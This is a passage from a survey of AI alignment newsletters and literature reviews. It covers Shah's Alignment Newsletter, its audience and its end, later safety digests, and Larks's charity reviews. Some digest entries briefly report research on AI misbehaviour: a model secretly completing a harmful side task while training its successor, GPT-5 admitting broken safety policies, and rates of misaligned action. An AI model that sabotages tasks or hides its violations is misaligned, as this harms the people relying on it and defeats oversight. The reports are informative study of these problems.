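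Shah's first paragraph covers about the same material. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) as Gopher but trained on four times as much data, so the two used the same amount of training compute. He then tells readers they can skip to his opinion, since the rest of the summary is quantitative detail.

That detail explains where the answer comes from. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *D* the amount of data and *C* the compute. Each pass through the model takes computation in proportion to *N*, and the number of passes grows in proportion to *D*, so *C* is proportional to *N* × *D*. Suppose that the best choices of *N* and *D* follow power laws:

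$$N(C)=k_N C^{a},\qquad D(C)=k_D C^{b}$$

Their product must be proportional to *C*, so *a* + *b* = 1, and the only open question is the value of *a*.

The researchers estimated *a* in three ways, and Shah explained the one he liked best. In that method, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of several sizes, each on as much data as the budget allowed. They plotted each model's final loss, a measure of its prediction errors, against its size and fitted a parabola. They took its lowest point as their estimate of the best size for that budget. They then repeated this for other budgets and fitted *a* to the results, which gave 0.49. The other two methods gave 0.5 and 0.46.

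Shah then compared this with the estimates in the original paper on such scaling laws, which were 0.74 for *a* and 0.26 for *b*. For ten times as much compute, the old estimates imply training a model 5.5 times as large (10 to the power 0.74) on 1.8 times as much data, while the new ones imply increasing both 3.2 times. This comparison, which a researcher who had planned around the old figures would most need, isn't in the abstract.

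Shah thought the result's effect on forecasts of advanced AI depended on the forecasting method. People who extrapolate from past progress should expect advanced AI sooner, because developers could now get better models from the same compute. Other forecasters estimate how large a model has to be, and then when people will be able to afford to train it. Their date might move later, because the result implies that a model of any given size needs more compute. Shah wasn't sure whether they should also lower their estimate of the size.

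After reading this entry, a subscriber could explain the method to a colleague but could not judge how well the parabolas fitted the data. The entry also connected the paper to a forecasting debate that the paper's abstract doesn't mention. A good entry could add even more for forum posts, which often have no abstract. Issue 149 summarised a post in which Paul Christiano proposed studying "low-stakes" alignment, where no small number of an AI's decisions can do much harm. Shah explained which difficulties this assumption removes and which remain. In his accompanying opinion, he said he liked the assumption because it was about the AI's surroundings rather than the AI itself, and so was harder to exploit unfairly.

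### Subscribers and hours

Shah reviewed the newsletter in April 2019 and again in April 2021. Subscriptions almost tripled between the two reviews, but a smaller share of subscribers opened each email.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
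| Clicks per issue | about 90–130 | about 100 |

The rates imply that about as many people followed a link in 2021 as in 2019, although twice as many opened the email. Shah thought readers were less likely to click because his summaries explained more and each issue had fewer items that might interest them. He also expected some subscribers to lose interest without unsubscribing. The figures fit both explanations, and he didn't have the data to separate them.

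Some of the newsletter's early growth came from publicity. In July 2018, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed it among his favourites in a tweet, and 112 people subscribed that week. The blog Slate Star Codex mentioned it on 30 July and LessWrong curated issue 13 on 1 August, and the list grew by 29 that week. The newsletter later grew without any promotion by Shah, who doubted that people who arrived through publicity would understand what he wrote.

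Shah didn't know who most of his readers were. He estimated that at most 100 to 200 of the 889 could be researchers on AI safety or policy. One reader tried to account for the rest by estimating that about a thousand people in effective altruism were considering a career in AI risk. Shah found this roughly plausible, but he would have estimated that 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field.

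He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or future). Two were AI researchers sympathetic to that concern, three were students, three had an interest in AI and existential risk, and two were involved with AI startups. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, and he couldn't easily find the other five. He had met eight of the 25 and heard of two more. He found it very hard to work out why any of those he didn't already know had subscribed.

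The six researchers are the most interesting group, because Shah hoped the newsletter would raise the field's reputation among AI researchers in general. Six out of 25 suggests a little over 200 such subscribers, although with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from about 80 to 400.

Each issue took about 15 hours of Shah's time. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who began contributing summaries in the autumn of 2018, added two to five hours between them. Over the first year, Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter. He would have spent about half of that time reading papers anyway, so he estimated that the newsletter took an extra 300 to 400 hours, about as much as two of his research projects combined, including writing the papers and giving talks.

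If 100 to 200 researchers read every issue, and an hour of their time was worth as much as an hour of Shah's, an issue had to save each of them between 4.5 and 9 minutes to make up for the fifteen hours he spent on it. Learning that one paper wasn't worth opening could save that much, but only for people who would otherwise have looked at it, and Shah mainly hoped to interest researchers in subfields they weren't following. He couldn't tell whether he was doing so. His best guess was that the newsletter was worth the time, with a real chance that he would change his mind if he knew what readers got from it.

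### Few comments

Shah's uncertainty came partly from a lack of replies. Not counting those from one colleague at CHAI, he received a comment on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the index of issues on LessWrong, shows no comments on 34 of the first 52 issues. Later issues were somewhat more likely to receive comments, with none on 48 of the remaining 121.

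He considered several explanations. Perhaps people used the newsletter only to find articles, or perhaps it was so sensible that nobody objected. He thought he was most likely writing things that people hadn't known but agreed with as soon as they read them. This worried him, since people who agree so easily may not be learning much.

One reader had a more practical explanation. Most subscribers read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment on the forum, while people who opened it on LessWrong might not care about the paper being discussed. The reader suggested a separate forum post for each important paper. Shah doubted that many other people would comment on these posts but thought the idea was worth trying. The same reader supported the rule against strong criticism and said the rule also left less to correct.

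Issue 80, on why AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, has 95 comments, nearly five times as many as any other issue. Its claim about the whole field gave people something to argue about, unlike a fair summary of a robotics paper.

### Fewer papers, longer explanations

At first Shah wrote summaries he later called advertisements, which described a paper's problem and results so that readers could decide whether to read it. Over time he wrote more explanations, which also gave the main insight, defined jargon and worked through examples, so that readers could learn the idea without reading the paper. He sometimes devoted a whole issue to one subject, such as a long report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons.

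In 2019 Rohin Shah had worried that there would soon be too much to summarise. Two years later the field was producing more, but he was covering fewer articles per issue. After a year and a half in the field, he had still found everything confusing and changed his opinions every few months, but by 2021 he had a framework he trusted and was working out its details. He increasingly chose articles that were interesting in light of that framework, and said that other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set.

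He told readers about this change and advised them not to treat selection as an evaluation of anyone's work. He chose work partly by how well it fit his own understanding of alignment, and even by that standard he often misjudged a paper's importance. He also selected for ideas that other researchers would benefit from knowing, so he might leave out steady progress on a familiar problem even when it mattered a lot. He warned that the newsletter had become a worse guide to what the field was doing, though he still thought it was pretty good.

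Readers who followed this advice could use the newsletter safely, but those who used only the spreadsheet may not have seen the advice. A paper might be missing because it was poor or unfashionable, because Shah found its subject difficult, or because he never got round to reading it.

### The danger of a shared source

Shah believed that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, and the one possible harm he took seriously was an information cascade, in which people accept a belief because others seem to hold it, making it look better supported to the next person. If Shah made a mistake and a hundred researchers repeated it, they might take their agreement for a hundred independent judgements.

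He thought the danger was small. The newsletter covered so many ideas that some readers would forget any particular one, so only a large idea he repeated often could spread this way. His best example was his disagreement with the view of AI risk associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had expressed this disagreement often, but the view was still common among researchers. He also doubted that established researchers would adopt a whole outlook just because their colleagues had, although they might give those colleagues' opinions too much weight.

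A commenter agreed and noted that the newsletter separated summaries from opinions, so readers could tell the authors' claims from Shah's. As a remedy, the commenter suggested having more writers, ideally with two of them giving different opinions of the same paper.

These arguments are fairly convincing about readers' beliefs, but they don't address which papers readers notice. Even readers who judge every opinion for themselves can't object to the omission of a paper they have never heard of. One subscriber wrote that without the newsletter, they wouldn't know how to find all the relevant new work. Someone in that position would miss whatever Shah missed, including much of agent foundations. There is no record of how many people relied on him this much, and those who worked in a neglected subfield would presumably have known its literature anyway.

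The risk also grew after he assessed it. By 2021 he was relying more on his own views to make selections than he had in 2019, and most of the other writers had stopped contributing regularly.

### Recruits, a gap and two last issues

The newsletter slowed to one issue every two weeks in the summer of 2019. In August, Shah's *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported a backlog of more than 100 articles he would probably have liked to send out. The field was producing more, he had other work that seemed more important, and he was learning less from reading papers. Each issue already took eight to ten hours beyond the reading he would have done anyway, up from four or five, because he would now have read fewer papers for his own benefit.

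He also wanted help because he had got worse at seeing a post from its author's point of view as his own beliefs became more distinctive. He hoped that more writers would bring a wider range of opinions. He expected recruits to write at least 20 summaries, four of them in the first month, and said he might be able to pay them. He also wanted a publisher to take over formatting, proofreading and design.

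By late September the newsletter had eight active summarisers and a formal application process, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). All eight summarisers could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had become the publisher.

The plan worked for a while. The newsletter went back to a weekly schedule, Shah spent less time on it, and the recruits were easier to train than he had expected. Most of them wrote a fair number of good summaries. But by April 2021, more than half had stopped, the others contributed only occasionally, and Shah was again writing most of the content. He knew he would have to keep recruiting to maintain the team, and he decided not to because he now wanted to write a newsletter about his own views and cover fewer papers.

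That decision made Shah harder to replace. Contributors could summarise papers, but Shah chose the papers and provided the framework connecting them. After the first retrospective, a reader had proposed putting the newsletter under an independent organisation, with a grant or paid subscriptions to support an editor. Shah thought an organisation would take a lot of work to set up and bring little benefit. He said that if he worked on the newsletter full time, it would roughly double in length and people wouldn't read most of it.

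He had also promised in 2019 that if he decided to stop and most people still valued the newsletter, he would continue for three more months while he worked out what should happen to it. He did not want it to stop and start depending on his motivation.

Shah published nothing for several months in the first half of 2022. The newsletter still had more than 2,600 subscribers in May, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. Issue 172 came out on 5 July, as did the audio version, according to the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022). Shah apologised for the gap, saying that he had been very busy, was "also a bit tired of writing it" and lacked motivation. He intended to start again but couldn't commit to a weekly schedule. The issue had no paper summaries, only job advertisements and announcements. It still got 54 karma, more than all but three of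 the other issues, presumably because people were pleased to see the newsletter back.

Issue 173 followed about two weeks later with a full set of summaries, mostly of work on large language models. Some of the papers were more than six months old. Shah did not announce that the newsletter was ending, but no more issues followed. The LessWrong index still ended at issue 173 in November 2025, and in February 2026 the newest episode of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* was the recording of that issue from 21 July 2022. Between July 2023 and November 2025, he posted on LessWrong with DeepMind research, a short course and a hiring notice for his team.

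He gave reasons for the gap but not for stopping permanently. Since 2019, however, he had been reporting that he benefited less from the reading and that other work competed more for his time. His tiredness in 2022 fits that history better than a sudden change of plan would.

### Evidence of use

The best direct evidence of how readers valued the newsletter is a survey Shah ran in April 2021. It received 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate, from under 3% of subscribers. People in the field seemed much more likely to respond than ordinary readers. On a five-point scale from useless to amazing, respondents gave the newsletter as a whole an average of 4.47. Its regular summaries averaged 4.27, highlights 4.02, opinions 3.95 and its value as a source of interesting reading 3.91. The long single-topic summaries scored lowest, at 3.88.

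People who answer such a survey probably like the newsletter, so the high overall score doesn't mean much. The relative ratings are more informative. Shah had called the opinions the key feature and was writing more long explanations, but respondents rated both below an ordinary summary. He was surprised, since people had told him unprompted that they liked the long explanations, and decided to write somewhat fewer of them. In the written answers, respondents most often said that the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, especially with work that didn't appear on the Alignment Forum.

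Earlier comments were similar. A college student was learning about the field by looking up whatever was unclear in the summaries, and another reader planned to go back through the archive if they ever took up AI research. The comments are decent evidence that the newsletter helped people learn, but much weaker evidence that it changed what researchers worked on, because people mostly described staying informed rather than starting or dropping projects.

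Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded the newsletter as a podcast, and MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* lists 100 episodes. Xiaohu Zhu volunteered to translate the newsletter into Mandarin, and Shah hoped that this would bring in AI researchers in China. Neither effort came with audience figures, so they are better evidence that Miles and Zhu valued the newsletter than that it gained more readers.

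Many of the clearest citations of old summaries came from Shah himself. The entries and notices in issue 173 refer back to seven earlier issues, so a reader who had forgotten what a scaling law was could find the original explanation. These references formed a small version of the cumulative record that the forums lacked, but it grew only while he kept writing. Of the seven links to his first retrospective that LessWrong lists, five are also from his own posts. The other two are from copies of one announcement for ML Safety Updates, a newsletter that began in October 2022, three months after issue 173.

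The spreadsheet was more likely to last than the emails because its rows were already sorted and labelled, so people could search them or build on them. Shah recommended that busy readers use the newsletter mainly through the spreadsheet, and in 2021 he expected it to get a friendlier interface soon. The only regular use he described was his own searching. He had said he was unusually well placed to benefit because he had chosen the categories and knew what was in them.

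## Newsletters and digests after the Alignment Newsletter

Shah named no successor when the Alignment Newsletter stopped in July 2022, and no single publication has fully replaced it, though several newsletters do parts of what it did. Some ran at the same time as Shah's, one is older, and many are meant for people who will never do alignment research.

### Who reads what

The closest successor to the Alignment Newsletter was the ML Safety Newsletter, which Dan Hendrycks started in about 2021. Hendrycks, who had summarised papers for Shah, directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to the Center's *MLSN #9*, the newsletter covers empirical safety research for machine-learning researchers in general. Shah had hoped to reach the same readers, but the newsletter's empirical focus excludes much of the theory that appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

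Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, began a weekly digest called ML Safety Updates in October 2022. It covered forum posts as well as papers. In April 2023, for example, Apart summarised an argument that individual humans are too inconsistent for an AI to align with, along with new papers on interpretability. Volunteers translated the digest into Spanish. Each issue also advertised courses, jobs and Apart's own hackathons.

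Three other researchers have written digests alongside their main work. Daniel Paleka started "AI safety takes" in about 2022, during a PhD. Johannes Gasteiger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, started AI Safety at the Frontier in 2024. Each month he picks the best papers on the most capable models, a choice he calls "obviously, subjective" on the page *AI Safety at the Frontier* in Reletter, a newsletter directory. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind sends out new preprints roughly weekly. Dotiwalla also keeps a full list online, according to Reletter's *AI Safety Papers*. That list is the closest counterpart to Shah's spreadsheet.

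Policy readers have more choice than they did in 2022. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at the Economist, launched Transformer in 2024 to inform decision-makers about AI that could reshape society. Filan (2025) interviewed him about it in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, as one attempt to improve press coverage that AI researchers often complain about. Jonas Freund's weekly newsletter combines research summaries with company and policy news, according to Reletter's *AI Risk Management Newsletter*. Reletter's *AI Policy Perspectives* describes another newsletter, whose contributors choose four safety papers a month for policy readers.

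The Center for AI Safety added the *AI Safety Newsletter* for the general public in April 2023 and promises that readers need no technical background. It mostly covers current events. Its archive has twelve issues from June to November 2026, and only two of their headings mention a technical report or a safety benchmark. The others are about model releases, elections, lawsuits and cyberattacks.

Two long-running writers write for more than one audience. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written Import AI in some form every week since 2016, according to the blog post *The Mind at the Frontier* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz publishes a very long weekly round-up. His *AI #174* covers Google's plans for controlling untrustworthy AI alongside a medical scanner, a congressional primary and a customer's lawsuit over access to a model.

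| Publication | Writer or publisher | Began | Usual frequency | Recent issue | Treatment of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import AI | Jack Clark | 2016 | Weekly | No. 482, November 2026 | Reports, then comments on implications |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Center for AI Safety | 2021 | Irregular | No. 19, March 2026 | Reports, with little criticism |
| AI safety takes | Daniel Paleka | 2022 | Monthly | November 2025 | Latest posts are essays |
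| Apart's digest | Apart Research | October 2022 | Weekly | No. 28, April 2023 | Mostly reports |
| Weekly AI posts | Zvi Mowshowitz | Early 2023 | Weekly | No. 174, June 2026 | Comments on almost everything |
| AI Safety Newsletter | Center for AI Safety | April 2023 | Fortnightly | No. 86, November 2026 | Mainly news |
| AI Safety at the Frontier | Johannes Gasteiger | 2024 | Monthly | May and June 2026 | Assesses each paper |
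| Transformer | Tarbell Center | 2024 | Weekly, plus articles | – | Journalism |
| AI Safety Papers | Xerxes Dotiwalla | By April 2025 | Roughly weekly | April 2026 | Mainly lists |

### What became of the researcher's opinion

Gasteiger comes closest to Shah's method. *Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) has an entry on whether AI models behave worse because their training text is full of stories about AI behaving badly. The entry first explains that this matters because most of a model's training consists of predicting such text, and developers usually try to instil good behaviour only afterwards. It then describes the experiment, in which researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) and varied only the writing about AI. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time on a set of test questions. Removing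 the writing about AI lowered this to 31 percent, adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 percent.

Gasteiger notes that the test was multiple-choice, so nobody observed the models acting, and that the models were small and each version was trained only once. He also notes that after further training, the model given stories of bad AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, which nobody has explained. He still judges the main finding well supported. That seems right for the fall from 45 to 9 percent, but with one run per version, the rise from 45 to 51 percent could easily be chance.

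A researcher could decide from this entry whether to read the paper, and would know what to look for. But Gasteiger doesn't put his opinion under a separate heading as Shah did, so it can be hard to tell whether a caveat is his or the paper's. His selection is also narrower. All seven items in the January issue are papers rather than forum posts, and five have authors at Anthropic, his employer. Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research, so this may fairly reflect the month's work, but a reader who relied on this digest alone would still see the field from Anthropic's perspective.

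Items in the ML Safety Newsletter follow a fixed format of a one-sentence summary, a description and a passage on why the paper matters. The lead item in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when it had broken its safety policy. A second model checked each confession, and GPT-5 received reward for an accurate report whether or not it had misbehaved. The description explains well why the researchers kept confession training apart from training on ordinary tasks, which was to ensure that only honesty earned reward in it. But it reports that GPT-5 confessed much more often than before without giving a figure. It also accepts that every missed confession came from confusion rather than concealment, without explaining how anyone could tell.

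Another entry in the same issue, on a paper about conversations with Claude, has a misleading one-sentence summary. It states that a growing number of users are becoming disempowered, which roughly means handing over their judgement to the model, but the researchers did not establish this. According to the description below the summary, they found it hard to measure actual disempowerment from chats. The potential for it rose over time in conversations on which users had left feedback, but the people who leave feedback may have changed. A third entry covers work by the newsletter's own publisher on compressing stolen models and includes no criticism.

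Clark usually comments more on what a result could lead to than on whether the evidence supports it. In *Import AI 481*, he covered a Scale AI test in which a model helped to train its successor while secretly carrying out a harmful side task. He listed the tasks and models, and reported that the side task was in place at the end of 135 of 374 attempts. This is a good description of a safety experiment, but such items share limited space with news from the rest of AI. Issue 482 covered software for Huawei chips, a test of scientific judgement, a startup and a set of drone images, and finished with a short story.

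These digests are faster and broader than the Alignment Newsletter, and they report a good deal on policy, which Shah seldom covered. But readers no longer have a regular source of specialist opinion on theoretical forum posts. A new post on agent foundations could easily go unmentioned in all of the digests, although Shah's coverage of that subject was already thin.

### Two digests on "Teaching Claude Why"

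In May 2026, Anthropic published "Teaching Claude Why", on training a model on the reasons for good behaviour instead of only on examples of it. Gasteiger's *Paper Highlights of May and June* summarises the result as showing that teaching models why, in diverse contexts, produces alignment training that generalises. *Saturday, May 9, 2026*, from an apparently automated daily digest, recommends the same work as the week's "cleanest" reason to change how one fine-tunes a model. The digest reports that misalignment fell from 22 to 3 percent, with a 28-fold gain in token efficiency.

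The daily digest's figures make the result look bigger and more certain, but they mean little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted as misalignment, which the recommendation doesn't explain. Gasteiger's sentence has no figures, but it mentions the diversity of contexts, a condition the digest omits. An engineer who followed the digest might teach a model the reasons for good behaviour in one narrow setting and see no improvement elsewhere.

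Unlike Shah's newsletter, the daily digest includes a note of what it skipped. On that day, the skipped items were mostly product publicity and months-old posts that had reappeared in its feeds.

### Which ones slowed down, and who pays for the rest

The digests that individual researchers wrote in their spare time have been the least regular. According to Reletter's *Daniel Paleka's Newsletter*, Paleka had published nothing for seven months by mid-2026. The five latest posts, all from about November 2025, were essays. In one, Paleka was glad to have written 34 posts during the PhD. In June 2026, Gasteiger's newest issue was still January's, and the next one covered two months. Neither researcher seems to have announced a reason for the gap.

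Against Moloch is a newer newsletter that appears on LessWrong. Its writer spends several hours a day keeping up with AI and calls this "a ridiculous amount of work".

An organisation's backing doesn't guarantee regular issues either. The ML Safety Newsletter has never been monthly, although Apart's digest described it that way in 2023. Its first nine issues came out about every two months on average, and the next ten about every three and a half months. The subreddit */r/mlsafety*, which shared papers and linked to the newsletter, had 340 subscribers, and the copy from December 2024 has no post later than June. Apart stopped the video version of its own digest in April 2023 "for a short while". The digest's newest available script is from later that month and advertises a hackathon in May, with no hint that the digest was about to end.

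The AI Safety Newsletter comes out more regularly, with twelve issues in 23 weeks in the second half of 2026. *Import AI* is more regular still. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) came out on 10 August, and 14 more issues followed in the next 15 weeks.

About a year after starting Transformer, Hashim turned it from a mostly one-person weekly into a newsroom with a managing editor, a reporter and an opinion editor. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), most of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, the funder that surveyed people about LessWrong's influence. Transformer accepts no advertising or sponsorship, and its funders don't choose or review its stories.

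The Center for AI Safety publishes its newsletters for free and asks for donations to the Center as a whole, as in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Clark asks readers who want to support Import AI to subscribe. Gasteiger, Paleka and Dotiwalla publish only free issues, so their digests presumably depend on salaries or stipends they receive for other work.

### Recordings and machine-written digests

Robert Miles read the Alignment Newsletter aloud, but software now does most of the narration. The Nonlinear Library uses text-to-speech to turn posts from LessWrong and the effective altruism community into podcast episodes. In December 2023 it released an audio version of a post in which RobertM asked people to review the posts nominated for LessWrong's annual review. The episode's text still has a footnote inviting people to click a link, which is no use to someone who is only listening. The AI Safety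 Newsletter also has an audio edition, and its links in the feed for AI Safety Newsletter (2026) are tagged as AI narration. Play Podcasts' *AI Safety Newsletter* lists 78 episodes, about 20 hours of audio.

These recordings let people listen to a text instead of reading it, and the Nonlinear Library also selects what to record. They don't shorten or check the text, so a post that is confusing to read is unlikely to be clearer in a synthetic voice.

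Automated digests are meant to do more of Shah's job, and they are appealing because there are so many papers. The Guardrail, a weekly digest that began in January 2026 and appears to be automated, selected its top ten papers from 731 one week and 664 another. At Shah's pace of five minutes per decision, one person would need about 61 hours to look through 731 papers, not counting the time to write summaries.

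The Guardrail also explains why each paper matters, but the explanations don't always help. One week in May 2026, its top entry covered a paper that found forcing models to comply with instructions made them worse at judging what they know. The explanation called this a "critical failure mode" and mostly repeated the finding.

Nobody seems to have measured how accurate such summaries are. Alignment Research Feed, a site that attaches short unsigned summaries to new posts, has one for the ML Safety Newsletter issue about confessions. The summary correctly names the subjects of all four papers in one sentence. But it attributes "dual-use risks" to both the hacking research and the work on stealing models, whereas the newsletter used that term only for hacking, which can help defenders as well as attackers. It also describes a fellowship as being for AI safety research, when the fellowship is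 for economists, lawyers and other scholars who study AI's effects on society.

These are small mistakes, and one entry can't establish an error rate. A bigger problem for readers is that the sentence contains so little information. For the disempowerment paper, it mentions only patterns that raise concerns about society. It omits both the newsletter's exaggerated claim and the careful description that could have corrected it.

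### Evidence of use

The little evidence available mostly measures attention. Transformer had "thousands" of sign-ups when it expanded, but the other main newsletters give no subscriber numbers comparable to Shah's.

The ML Safety Newsletter gets little response on LessWrong. The three issues that Blair, its current writer, posted there between November 2025 and March 2026 received 5, 14 and 6 karma and three comments in total. Blair's post about Gemini 3, a Google model, got 178 karma and 42 comments in the same period. These numbers suggest that the newsletter rarely starts a discussion where alignment researchers would see it, though it may still be read, since most readers probably use email, as with Shah's newsletter. Likes on the newsletters' own pages are also few, with 16 to 56 for recent issues of the AI Safety Newsletter, at most six for Gasteiger's and at most two for Dotiwalla's.

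There are a few signs that other projects reuse these newsletters. *The Mind at the Frontier* looks back over 50 issues of Import AI and repeats a finding from one of them, that the average number of steps an AI could complete in a simulated cyberattack rose from 1.7 to 9.8 in 18 months. Alignment Research Feed uses software to summarise Import AI and the ML Safety Newsletter. Neither example involves a digest leading a researcher to change a project or a funder to change a grant.

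## Surveys of the field by one or two authors, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, a few people working alone or in pairs tried to explain how the field fits together, which readers of weekly digests had to work out for themselves. The longest series was the annual *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* by Larks, a pseudonymous author with a background in institutional investment. Larks published six editions, the first in December 2016, for people deciding where to donate. He compared the job to rating health charities, or to a securities analyst's work on companies.

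### From papers to a donation

In each edition, Larks went through the field one organisation at a time. He read what each had published over the year, wrote a paragraph of summary and comment on each important paper, and asked about the organisation's money and staff. He then weighed the research against the budget and decided where to donate. Each review covered December to November so that it could come out before American donors made their end-of-year donations.

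Larks relied on his own judgement because nobody can measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI, whereas people who rate health charities can estimate the years of life a donation saves. In the first edition, he considered how much insight or progress a paper offered and how likely it was that researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway.

That year Larks listed five pieces of work as the most valuable. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also contributed to a third, and one was a collaboration between DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). MIRI had spent about $1.75 million and FHI about $1.4 million. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, because it addressed the problem more directly, but he thought nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped. He donated to both, giving somewhat more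 to MIRI, and gave a smaller amount to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had run on about $170,000. He published his decision in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their own minds before reading it.

In later editions he also estimated how urgently each organisation needed money:

$$\text{years of reserves}=\frac{\text{cash and pledged funding}}{\text{next year's planned budget}}$$

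In 2021, the forecasting group AI Impacts had about $340,000 and planned to spend $650,000 a year, so its money would last about half a year. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had about $11 million and planned to spend $1.75 million a year, enough for more than six years. Larks gave little weight to appeals from charities that wanted much more than 18 months of reserves, though he treated the figures as only suggestive.

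Larks's comments on papers could be useful to people with no money to donate. In 2021 he praised a paper on agents that learn by imitation and ask for help when they are unsure. He pointed out that the accompanying forum post plainly connected the work to mesa-optimisers (trained models that pursue goals of their own), but the paper never used the term. An academic who read only the paper could easily have missed why alignment researchers cared about it.

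Like Rohin Shah, Larks mostly refrained from harsh criticism. He thought the field was producing a lot of weak work and that ignoring it had a downside, because he had sometimes learned only by chance that people he respected thought little of a paper he admired. But he disliked conflict and didn't want to break the convention on his own. He did voice doubts about particular arguments, so his reviews contain more open disagreement than you would expect from this policy.

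### Five times as many papers

| | 2016 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Research and strategy organisations | 11 | 23 |
| Funders and support organisations | 3 | 8 |
| Works discussed individually | About 25 | Nearly 120 |
| Organisations sent a draft | 6 | At least 22 |
| Main donation | MIRI and FHI | Long-Term Future Fund |

In 2016 Larks expected a second attempt to go much more efficiently, but by 2021 he was apologising for cutting corners. He covered only a sample of the output of the Center for Human-Compatible AI and left out a lot of good work from the Alignment Forum. He wrote that he was spending more of his time collecting scattered information and less on analysis, and he advertised for a research assistant to email organisations and fill in a spreadsheet.

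Published papers had also become less useful for deciding where to donate. Many of the groups whose research he liked best were inside companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for him to assess them. After reading more than a hundred works, he left the choice to other evaluators by giving to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers and small projects. He did this even though he had just criticised the Fund's record-keeping. The total on its website was about eight months, 55 grants and $3.5 million out of date. One reader wished he had also picked a favourite among the research organisations, because large funders and the Fund itself could have learned from his choice.

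Readers also had to trust that Larks was impartial. He warned that he might have a conflict of interest with any organisation in the 2021 edition and couldn't disclose the conflicts individually. A reader argued that such a broad warning was unhelpful and asked him to label each organisation with no conflict, a mild one or a serious one. Larks agreed that this would be more useful and had tried it in a draft, but another ethical constraint prevented him from revealing which organisations were affected.

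### Why Larks stopped

Larks posted the last edition on 23 December 2021. On 30 August 2022, he announced in *Larks's Quick takes* (Larks, 2022) that he would not write another and invited someone else to take over. He said that the reviews took a lot of time, he was busy, and he now had many conflicts of interest. He had also started them partly to stay involved in the community, and he no longer needed them for that.

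His other reason was that small donors had less use for the advice. If they gave to a large organisation that Open Philanthropy or the FTX Foundation supported, they would mostly replace money that those funders would have provided anyway. If they chose a large organisation that both had rejected, they were probably making a mistake. If they found a small organisation that neither funder had heard of, Larks probably couldn't help them. The argument weakened within three months, when FTX collapsed that November.

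Two people who replied thought the reviews might now matter more. Nuño Sempere suggested that they could change the minds of large funders, and asked whether a research assistant would help. Ozzie Gooen agreed that there were more decisions to inform, but said Larks's time had also become more valuable. A reader of *Larks's shortform*, a copy of the notice, had never cared about the donation question but used the reviews to catch up on missed research, and told beginners to pick a dozen interesting papers from each one. Another said they had informally committed to taking over, but no 2022 edition seems to have followed.

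Larks later described the reviews as a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and said he never knew how many people they helped. They got a lot of karma, but so did posts that took far less effort. The last edition has 176 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, while his link to the news that OpenAI had fired Sam Altman has 133. After he had stopped, somebody from Manifund, a funding platform, offered to pay him retroactively or to commission reports for 2022 and 2023, but lack of money had not been among his reasons for stopping.

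### Maps for researchers and newcomers

Other surveys from these years were single posts, and their writers wanted to explain the research rather than to direct donations.

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) was for people who already knew the field and wanted to compare complete plans. Hubinger judged each plan by whether its training objective was good, whether the trained model would pursue that objective, whether developers could afford the training, and whether the resulting system would be capable enough to compete. Another post from 2020, *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, collected surveys and reading lists for anyone who wanted to map the field.

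Neel Nanda wrote *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* after several confusing months of trying to enter the field. Good overviews already existed, so he concentrated on why people did each kind of work. He grouped research by what its proponents think needs to be done to make the development of highly capable AI safer. One group, for instance, favours work that would help in many possible futures, because they are unsure how advanced AI will arrive or what will go wrong.

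*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), was the most detailed map of the field. Its table has 24 rows, each for an organisation, a research group or an approach, with columns for the problem, the method and the number of people. Below the table, Larsen and Lifland explain each approach and give their opinions of it. They spent about 75 hours on the post, and Larsen wrote about 85 percent of it, mostly during a summer at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

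Larsen and Lifland expected mistakes and relied on the idea that the quickest way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. People from DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and the Center on Long-Term Risk corrected the entries for their organisations, and a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research supplied a missing one, which Larsen and Lifland copied into the post. The corrections made the table more accurate but also meant that some groups were partly describing themselves.

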